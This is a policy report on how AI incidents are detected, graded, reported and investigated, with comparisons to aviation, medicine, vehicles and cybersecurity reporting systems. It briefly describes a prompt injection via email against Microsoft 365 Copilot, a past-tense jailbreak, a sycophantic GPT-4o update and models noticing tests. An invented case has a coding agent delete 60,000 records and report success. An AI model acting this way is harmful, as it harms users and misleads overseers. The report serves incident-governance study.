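# Reporting, grading and responding to incidents with general-purpose AI after release, and what regulators may see

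## What happens between an AI incident and a decision about it

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. American writers often say "foundation model" for much the same thing, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). When one of these models causes harm, or nearly does, someone has to notice, judge how bad it is, decide what to do and tell the people who need to know. Usually different people in different organisations do these things, and none of them has all the information.

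A model's developer, or "provider" in EU law, is the company that trains it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a bank that uses one for its help desk. Release means making the model available outside the developer. Some developers let anyone download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Others keep the weights and sell access online. If something goes wrong, a developer can switch off an online service but cannot recall a downloaded copy.

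There is usually more software between a model and the person using it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and other components. An AI agent is a system that can also act, using tools such as a browser or a code editor to work through a task in many steps with little supervision.

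### Why some failures appear only after release

Developers test their models before release, but the tests predict real use poorly. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. One reason for it is that people try more things than any test team can list in advance. For example, researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to get past a model's safety training. Further training can also change a model in ways that standard tests miss. In one study, models trained further to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

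Giving a model tools creates dangers that the model alone does not have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Security testers put malicious instructions in an email, which the agent read along with the rest of the mailbox, and the testers could then extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Testing the model without a mailbox would not have found this flaw.

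Developers also keep changing models that people already use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues report OpenAI's explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. Tests have become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

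### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Most definitions start from the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Writing for it, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, divide events by whether harm has actually happened. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

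- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, so the OECD counts it as a hazard.

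Wei and Heim (2025), by contrast, count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They use "hazard" for a flaw in the system that has not yet met the circumstances in which it becomes dangerous. For example, an agent with permission to delete files it has no need to delete would be a hazard. A broader usage also counts as an incident any event in which an AI system broke a limit that people had set for it, whether or not harm followed. This usage includes many of the events of 2026.

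*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of words affects which events companies monitor and report. Most definitions in policy, including the one in the EU AI Act, are based on harm that has already occurred.

Severity is how bad an incident was or could have been. Perset and Aranda drew eleven dimensions of harm from more than 30 standards and laws, including scale, type and reversibility. For the OECD's reporting form, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A death makes an incident serious, as does a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD leaves the exact meaning of "serious" to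 each country and accepts that many small incidents can add up to a serious one.

### One deletion, from detection to lessons

The routine for handling incidents comes from cybersecurity. Standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international body ISO set out phases of detection, response, recovery and later improvement. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for AI agents, takes these standards as its background. For general-purpose models, it helps to split the phases further into detecting an event, preserving the evidence, grading the event, choosing a response, notifying others, investigating the cause and sharing the lessons. These steps overlap, and people often have to respond before they understand what happened.

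An invented case helps show who knows what. A developer releases a model, and a software company, the deployer, uses it to build a coding agent that it sells to small businesses. One customer, a chain of veterinary clinics, asks the agent on a Friday evening to remove duplicate entries from its patient database. The agent writes and runs a script that deletes 60,000 treatment records, then reports that the job is done. Wei and Heim's list of real harms includes a similar case from 2025, in which a general-purpose system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

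**Detecting.** On Saturday morning a receptionist opens a file and finds it empty. For some hours only the clinics know. The deployer's servers recorded a permitted command that ran without an error. The developer screens its model's traffic with automatic classifiers, some instant and some slower, but these mostly look for harmful or forbidden content, and deleting database rows is ordinary programming. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure is only a rough guide to cases like this one, where the share could easily be higher.

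**Preserving evidence.** By the time the clinics phone the deployer, the evidence may already be disappearing, because logs expire and engineers who try to help will alter the system that someone later needs to examine. Ezell and colleagues argue that to explain an agent's failure, an investigator needs logs of what the user typed, what the agent did and what its tools returned. The investigator also needs the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with every use), details of the tools, and the chain of thought (the text in which the model works out its next step).

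In the invented case, these are in three places. The clinics have the damaged database and the previous night's back-up. The deployer has the system prompt, the list of permissions and the code that connects the model to its tools. The developer knows how it trained this version of the model and may hold the only full copy of the chain of thought. Keeping all of this also creates a privacy risk, because the logs contain pet owners' names and addresses, and attackers can sometimes recover identities even from pseudonymised data.

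**Grading.** The harm done was small. One business lost some property, and its staff can restore the back-up and retype Friday's entries by Monday. On the OECD's scale, that is an incident and nothing more serious. But severity also includes what could have happened, and the clinics cannot judge that. If the cause was some oddity in their own database, the problem is limited to them. If the latest version of the model tends to delete data it shouldn't, every product built on it has the same fault, including products that hospitals use. The deployer can search for similar complaints among its own customers, but only the developer can search across all deployers, and what it finds depends on how many of them contacted it.

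**Choosing a response.** *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, sorts the options by role. Deployers can disable an affected application or cut off a compromised integration. Providers can revoke access, roll back to an earlier version they know is safe, or restrict what agents may do. A change like this to a released model, or to access to it, is called a deployment correction.

Here the deployer could take away the agent's permission to delete anything in a live database, and would lose little by doing so. The developer could protect everyone at once by rolling back the new version, but that would disrupt every product that relies on it, and most of those were working well. Twenty complaints might justify a rollback, though one hardly would, and the developer has to decide somewhere in between, probably before it knows the cause.

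**Notifying.** By Monday the clinics and the deployer know about the incident. The developer knows if the deployer chose to tell it or had to under a contract. Whether a public authority hears depends on the reporting threshold, which is the condition an event must meet before someone has to report it. Current laws mostly tie that threshold to death, serious injury or serious damage, so the loss of a database that staff can restore over a weekend would probably not meet it.

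The clinics could still make a voluntary report. The OECD's form has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The field for the AI system's name and version is optional, which is practical because a veterinary clinic may not know whose model is inside the agent it bought. But a valid report can then leave out the name and version, the first thing an investigator would want to know.

**Investigating.** A root-cause analysis looks for the causes of an incident beyond its immediate trigger. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent failures into system factors, which lie in training and design, contextual factors, such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors in how the agent observed, understood or decided. Several could apply to the missing records at once. Perhaps training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks but never for stopping to ask. Perhaps the deployer gave the agent more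 access than the job needed. Or perhaps the connecting code cut off a warning from the database before it reached the model, which then acted on a mistaken understanding of the data. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and a different company would have to pay for it. The deployer can check the permissions and the code by itself, but not the training.

**Sharing lessons.** This step fails most often. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend on press reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs or chains of thought. Another company reading an entry about a coding agent and lost clinic records would learn that such things happen, but not how to prevent them. Wei and Heim also point out that a reporting system can aim to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable, and that these aims often require opposite designs because the prospect of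 a fine discourages candid reports. Few systems pursue both aims.

### Where release begins

The agent in this story was on sale. Suppose instead that the developer's staff had been trying out the model a month earlier, with internet access, and that it had got into the clinics' database and deleted the same records. The clinics would have suffered the same loss from an unreleased model.

The boundary of "after release" is therefore contested. Models also act on the outside world during testing and internal use, because staff give them tools and accounts to find out what they can do or to get work done. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened this way. Bengio and colleagues distinguish external deployment from internal deployment, in which a developer uses a system for its own purposes. They add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, and that outsiders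 know especially little about the internal systems.

The OECD's definition covers such cases because it includes harm from the development of a system as well as from its use. Perset and Aranda say explicitly that harm can occur before a system is in broad use, though their example, copyright infringement in training, is mild. Sidhu and colleagues take a narrower view, in which incident monitoring starts once a system is in production.

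There is a reasonable case for the narrower line when a failure stays within a test, because tests are meant to provoke failures and a developer that had to report every one might well test less. The case is much weaker once a failure reaches someone outside the test. The release date may then settle which law applies, but it has little bearing on how much harm the model could do.

### Who holds the evidence, and which events matter

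At nearly every step of the invented case, the developer had information that nobody else could get. Developers have reasons to keep such information private, such as intellectual property, competition and security. Bengio and colleagues accept these reasons as legitimate but note that secrecy can also hide bad practice. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call the result detection asymmetry. They argue that for most types of incident, almost no one but the developer can see the danger before harm occurs, and the developer has the least incentive to report it.

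The developer may also lack information. It may see that its model helped someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next, while the people who could assess the harm cannot see the conversation. Gomez and colleagues take this as an argument for mandatory reporting. It is a good argument, but a duty to report gives the regulator only what the developer chose to write down, unless the regulator can also look for itself.

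The amount of harm is also a poor guide to how much an event can teach. Gomez and colleagues assessed ten incidents against criteria for deciding which to escalate to an international level. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited the flaw. A rule that requires confirmed harm would miss most of what matters in such a case.

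Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that some events be reported before any harm is known. They set three conditions: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. Narrow conditions make sense because wider reporting duties burden companies and the authorities that must read the reports. A threshold low enough to catch every informative near miss would also bring in many trivial ones, and telling the two apart often requires logs that only the developer has. Aviation and other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

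## What aviation, medicine, road safety and cybersecurity had learned about reporting

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots reported the incident through their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots. But according to NASA's *ASRS*, there was then no way to pass such a warning to other airlines.

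The crash investigators uncovered the earlier near miss. They recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, set up an incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). People who write about AI incidents cite the resulting system as a model more often than any other.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

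The FAA first tried to run a reporting programme itself, in the spring of 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions in the air. People who had supplied information for that study believed the FAA had manipulated some of the data and left some out. Pilots were also reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

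The FAA therefore asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA does research on aviation but does not regulate it, so it would use reports of mistakes only to learn from them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with the FAA paying for most of it. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the rules name NASA as the recipient of reports, not just "some 'third party'".

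A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a form online or by post. One strip of the form has the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the form within five working days. They first look for crimes, which they refer to the Justice Department and the FAA, and for accidents, which they refer to the accident investigators and the FAA. These referrals include the reporter's name. All other reports stay with NASA.

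The analysts may then phone the pilot to ask what happened, which they could not do if the form were anonymous from the start. Afterwards NASA returns the strip to the pilot without keeping a copy, removes anything in the text that could identify the pilot or anyone else, and destroys the original. After that, even NASA cannot tell who wrote the report. The edited version may enter a public database, where the analysts combine several reports of one event into a single record.

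The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and its own regulations forbid it to use them in enforcement, apart from the exceptions for crimes and accidents. It may still hear of the altitude error in some other way, for example from a controller. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

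- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it

The returned strip is that proof. A safe harbour is a legal promise that a candid report will not be used to punish the person who made it. The safe harbour here is fairly narrow. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which an appeal board upheld a finding that someone's conduct was neither deliberate nor "inadvertent".

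The FAA originally waived discipline for everyone involved in an incident if any of them reported it in time. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it prevented proper enforcement of the rules. Pilots' and operators' organisations protested, and Bond settled for a compromise. Today's waiver covers only the person who filed the report.

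NASA's reporting program for aviation safety received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 the program had received more than 2.3 million reports in total and was usually receiving more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

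Few of these reports lead to an urgent alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, which it sends to whoever can fix the problem. NASA cannot order a fix, but recipients often make one. After a 2023 alert about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

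### Accident investigation and the no-blame rule

The ASRS excludes accidents because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, deals with them. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident. The FAA's definition of an accident, which Wei and Heim reproduce, covers events that happen between the time when the first person boards intending to fly and the time when the last person leaves, and that involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. This definition is precise enough that airlines are seldom unsure whether an event counts as an accident.

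The NTSB can demand evidence, examine wreckage and read flight recorders, none of which the ASRS can do. It then publishes what it believes caused the accident and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them because it has no power to make rules or fine anyone. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate because the board lacks these powers, is insulated from politics and lets outside parties take part in its investigations. They attribute part of this willingness to the access to information that participants get. American law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

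The international rule is similar. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Courts and regulators can still hold an airline responsible and punish it, but they do so in separate proceedings, and the investigators do not work for them.

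The NTSB therefore learns a great deal about a small number of events, which the people involved must report, while the ASRS receives a little information about each of a very large number of events that people choose to report.

### How much voluntary reporting misses

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how often incidents go unreported. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national or regional centre. To estimate how many side effects they miss or don't report, researchers can search intensively for side effects in a hospital or general practice and check which ones were reported to the centre. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed such an estimate. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between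 82% and 98%.

Doctors left most drug reactions unreported, even serious ones. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Another 19 studies examined specific serious reactions to specific drugs, where a doctor should have known what to look for, and the median was 85%.

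These studies used many different methods and are all at least twenty years old. Online forms and direct reports from patients may have improved reporting since then, but the reasons for under-reporting probably remain. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier review in which under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge of reporting and their attitudes toward it.

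Reporting can also be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. This is probably because a pilot who hits a bird usually knows it, whereas a doctor has to suspect that a drug, and not the illness, caused a rash or a failing liver. Like drug reactions, many harms from general-purpose AI are hard to recognize. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a tax form or a dose of medicine may never find out that it was wrong, or that a model produced it.

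The number of voluntary reports is a poor measure of safety. NASA warns in *ASRS* that its reports are not a representative sample of events, although people sometimes treat them as one. Reports to the ASRS fell by about 40%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, without flying becoming that much safer. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, and reports rose again as flights returned.

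### Duties to report: devices, vehicles and cyberattacks

Lawmakers can address underreporting by making reports compulsory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report, within 30 days, any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must also report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

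Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Mandatory near-miss reporting is unusual. Wei and Heim found that mandatory systems generally cover severe harm and that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. The FDA's rule shows that a law can define a near miss tightly enough to enforce. The test is what a recurrence would probably do, which a manufacturer that knows its device can usually judge. An AI developer might find this harder, because the same model does different things in different products.

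Making reporting mandatory does get reports filed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database.

Road vehicles are technically more similar to AI agents. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued a standing order to manufacturers and operators of vehicles that drive themselves or assist a driver with steering and speed. They must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For the most serious crashes, the original order required a first report within one day of learning of them and an update after ten days.

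NHTSA had amended the order three times by 2025. The third amendment extended the one-day reporting deadline to five days. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only notable result was a car that needed towing, and minor crashes of self-driving vehicles with damage of no more than $1,000. These changes spare companies some paperwork but make the record less complete.

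The order applies to test vehicles on public roads as well as to cars on sale, because both could hit a member of the public. If "after release" were defined the same way for AI, it would cover an unreleased model that staff had connected to the internet.

NHTSA acknowledges that the crash data have a built-in bias. A company whose cars transmit data after a crash learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it reports more. The figures alone are therefore not enough to rank the companies. AI incident reports would have the same bias if some developers monitored their models closely and others did not, and this could even give developers a reason to monitor less.

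Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Companies in sectors such as energy, water and health will have to tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In return, regulators may not take enforcement action on the basis of the report alone, and courts may not admit it as evidence. If a company does not report, CISA can issue a subpoena.

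The duty depends on a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. One difficulty is the number of existing requirements. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 federal count of 45 reporting requirements for cyber incidents across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. A company under attack may have to report the same event several times, in different forms and by different deadlines.

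### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries and described their reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident (safety, rights or security), how close the event came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. The table shows the dimensions on which the systems differ most. Workplace safety and healthcare are too decentralised for a single entry to be typical. Wei and Heim did not classify the vehicle order or CIRCIA, but both fit the same dimensions.

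| Industry | System | Who reports | Compulsory? | Main goal | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ASRS | Pilots, controllers and other staff | No | Learning | Publication without names |
| Aviation | NTSB | Aircraft operators | Yes | Learning | Investigation and publication |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statutory reports | Companies | Yes | Accountability | Publication, regulatory action |
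| Pharmaceuticals and devices | FDA device reporting | Manufacturers | Yes | Accountability | Publication, investigation, regulatory action |
| Pesticides | Environmental Protection Agency's manufacturer reports | Manufacturers | Yes | Accountability | Publication |
| Rail | Confidential Close Call Reporting System | Railway employees | No | Learning | Publication without names |
| Cybersecurity | Information sharing centres | Member organisations | No | Learning | Sharing among members |
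| Dams | National Performance on Dams Program | Engineers, agencies and others | No | Learning | Publication |
| Healthcare | State rules on severe incidents | Hospitals | Yes | Varies | Varies |
| Workplace safety | Mostly employers' own systems | Employees | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Road vehicles | NHTSA standing order | Manufacturers and operators | Yes | Accountability | Publication, investigation, possible recall |
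| Cybersecurity | CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies | Yes, under a final rule | Mostly learning | Analysis, warnings to others |

In most rows of the table, voluntary reporting systems aim at learning and compulsory ones at accountability. But the NTSB is a compulsory system that aims at learning, and Congress designed CIRCIA to be another. Both do this by limiting what anyone can do with the information afterwards. A legislature that wants candid reports from AI developers therefore does not have to make reporting voluntary.

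Wei and Heim suggest several reporting channels for AI rather than a single design, because different people know different things. In a European Commission poll that they cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. With AI, the deployer will likewise usually hear first, as the deployer of the coding agent did when the veterinary clinics lost their records. A law that binds only developers would not apply until the deployer had told the developer.

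For severe incidents, Wei and Heim favour compulsory reporting in stages: a short notice soon after discovery, then the details as the company finds them. They want a clear threshold, since companies exploit vague ones. When NHTSA's demands for documents about vehicle defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same fault that NHTSA had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

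Compulsory reports of severe harm would still cover only a small share of events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim therefore suggest adding voluntary channels where people can report near misses without punishment, and can stay anonymous if they fear for their jobs. They do not claim that such a system would be worth its cost for AI, because they did not weigh costs against benefits.

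### Should reports be kept apart from liability?

Aviation waives penalties, within limits, for people who report their own mistakes, because fear of a penalty discourages candid reports and the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. Eisenbraun notes that supporters of the original waiver claimed two other benefits. Reporters could describe what colleagues had done without getting them into trouble, and they would report cases in which they were not sure whether they had broken a rule.

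In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from disclosure in court, though survey answers don't always match behavior. A more worrying finding is that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear the records will appear in a lawsuit, which can leave investigators without evidence.

The drawback is that some wrongdoing goes unpunished, and in 1979 the FAA thought that drawback too great. The compromise since then has been to protect honest slips but exclude deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. The line is usually clear for a pilot who misreads an altitude, but much less clear for an AI company. Suppose a developer knows that its model sometimes deletes files without permission, but releases it because the company judges the risk to be small. The company did not intend any particular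 deletion, but it did decide to accept some. "Inadvertent" does not quite describe that decision, and a waiver written for pilots could excuse exactly the decisions that a regulator most needs to examine.

Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while AI developers are mostly not exposed to the dangers their users face. The ASRS protects individuals, while most AI proposals concern reports by companies. In *ASRS*, NASA describes problems that tend to arise when a company runs its own reporting system. Fear of liability can distort investigations even with some immunity, and managers may be tempted to suppress findings that put the company at a disadvantage. If the company doesn't share its data, others can't learn from what it found, as happened in 1974.

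### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Railways have tried to copy the ASRS with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA also runs and which has much the same design. But Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some of those left because they thought it ineffective. The number of companies may understate how many workers the system covers, since a short local line and a national carrier each count as one. Even so, a good design was evidently not enough to get companies to join.

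Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which are rare in the AI industry. Unions and pilots' associations bargained over the ASRS from the beginning, and agreed to recommend it only after the FAA promised to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

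Leaving out the names of the developer and model would weaken AI incident reports. A report about a badly placed airport sign is useful whoever wrote it and whatever they were flying, but a report about a coding agent that deletes files is much less useful if nobody may know which model it ran on. There are also so few leading developers that a detailed account could often identify one without naming it. Removing the name of the employee who reports would do less damage and would still protect the person most exposed to retaliation.

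*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) raises a broader objection. AI incidents happen in many industries, and no specialist teams investigate them as they do air crashes. The paper examined the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation. In 2023 the database's editors began inviting companies to respond to incidents involving their systems, but the paper found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had received a response.

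AI's use across many industries makes incidents harder to investigate, but this is perhaps the smaller difficulty. A hospital and a bank use AI for different purposes, and an investigator would need to understand both. Yet their products may rest on the same model, and a fault in that model could cause incidents in both. The NTSB investigates accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines as well as in the air, and calls in experts as it needs them.

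The lack of investigators matters more. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first crash in which an automated car killed a pedestrian. The researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, because public bodies had investigated the crash as a transport accident and published detailed reports. Most AI incidents are documented only in a few newspaper articles. The car's technology was no easier to understand than a chatbot's, but public bodies had the job of investigating the crash and the authority to do it.

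### Did reporting make flying safer?

Commercial flying became much safer over the decades in which the ASRS has operated, but NASA says in its anniversary account that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". NASA does link the system to several important changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and to question each other, and the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight.

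The ASRS's effect on safety is hard to measure. It opened to the whole of American aviation at once, so there is no group of airlines without it to compare. Many other things improved in the same years, including aircraft, engines, simulators and weather forecasts. After the crash of TWA 514, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to hit the ground, which alone should have prevented some similar accidents.

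In 1979, official evaluators asked people throughout aviation whether the ASRS had brought any safety benefits. Eisenbraun reports that pilots' and operators' groups named significant benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. Neither side was neutral, because they were then fighting over the immunity clause. The evaluators concluded that the ASRS had done well at its stated objective of increasing the flow of information. Success at that objective does not show that the system reduced accidents.

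Individual cases are better evidence. Someone reports a slippery runway or a misprinted chart, NASA sends an alert, and the airport resurfaces the runway or the FAA corrects the chart. Each step is on record, and it is reasonable to think that some of these repairs prevented a crash. The strongest case is the United near miss of 1974, although it happened before the reporting system existed. If TWA's pilots had received the same warning as United's, the crew of TWA Flight 514 would quite possibly have stayed above the mountain.

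Evidence of a measured effect on harm has to come from outside aviation. American states have different rules about data breaches, so researchers can compare them. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that compulsory reporting of breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. In states that closed the loophole for stolen encryption keys, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The suggested explanation is that companies took more care because they would have to report to a prosecutor. If so, the reports worked through accountability, which the ASRS was designed to avoid.

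## Collecting AI incidents and grading their severity, from 2018 onward

No public body investigates AI failures in general as the NTSB investigates crashes, so the fullest public record of these failures comes from the news. Since 2018 several groups have built collections of AI incidents, mostly from press articles. Three of these collections are large and still growing. People submit and edit the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and in AIAAIC, a repository that also covers controversies over algorithms and automation, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies mainly on software. All three cover AI of every kind, including facial recognition and self-driving cars as well as general-purpose models.

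### How the collections find, merge and label events

The AIID's editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. An entry usually begins when someone reads an article and submits it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors.

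An editor then decides whether the article describes a new incident or one already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in New Jersey. One headline reported that 24 workers went to hospital and another that 54 received treatment, but both articles covered the same incident. Russo and colleagues built a program that ranks existing incidents by how close they are in meaning to a new article, so that an editor can choose from a short list. It performed much better when given the article's text as well as its headline. The editors also label "variants", which repeat the causes and harms of an earlier incident, and "issues", which are harms that nobody has yet observed.

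AIAAIC also takes public submissions, which editors review. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used 342 of its records and notes that they read like short news stories. This makes them easy to read, but they are hard to combine with the AIID's records. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out that the two collections differ in structure and detail and share no set of categories.

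AIM finds incidents in news articles instead of relying on submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to describe the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The software compares articles within a moving window of four days, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after an accident may enter as a second event. Some entries are articles about a general trend rather than an event. The OECD used a different method before November 2024, according to its *Event Registry data* page, which makes comparisons over long periods risky.

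The AIID had 1,597 incident records on 27 July 2026. In the spring, AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections in September and counted 9,001 separate incidents since the start of 2016. This is fewer than AIM alone listed in the spring, because the team checked each AIM entry for actual harm and for a contribution by an AI system, then merged duplicates.

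### Why a count of news stories is not a rate of harm

When the number of entries rises, people may be noticing and reporting more failures, or using AI more, or each use may have become more dangerous, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Mengesha and colleagues also explain that before a harm reaches a database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. For a shocking answer from an American chatbot, all this can happen in a day. But if a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, the harm may never be detected if nobody affected can afford to sue and no journalist hears of it before the lender replaces the model.

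To show what a better estimate would need, Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found 8 matching entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

By contrast, the AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, because a few entries covered whole groups of cases. One of these was an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

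Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the actual numbers from OpenAI's published figures and from surveys and web traffic:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | about 60% | about 33% |

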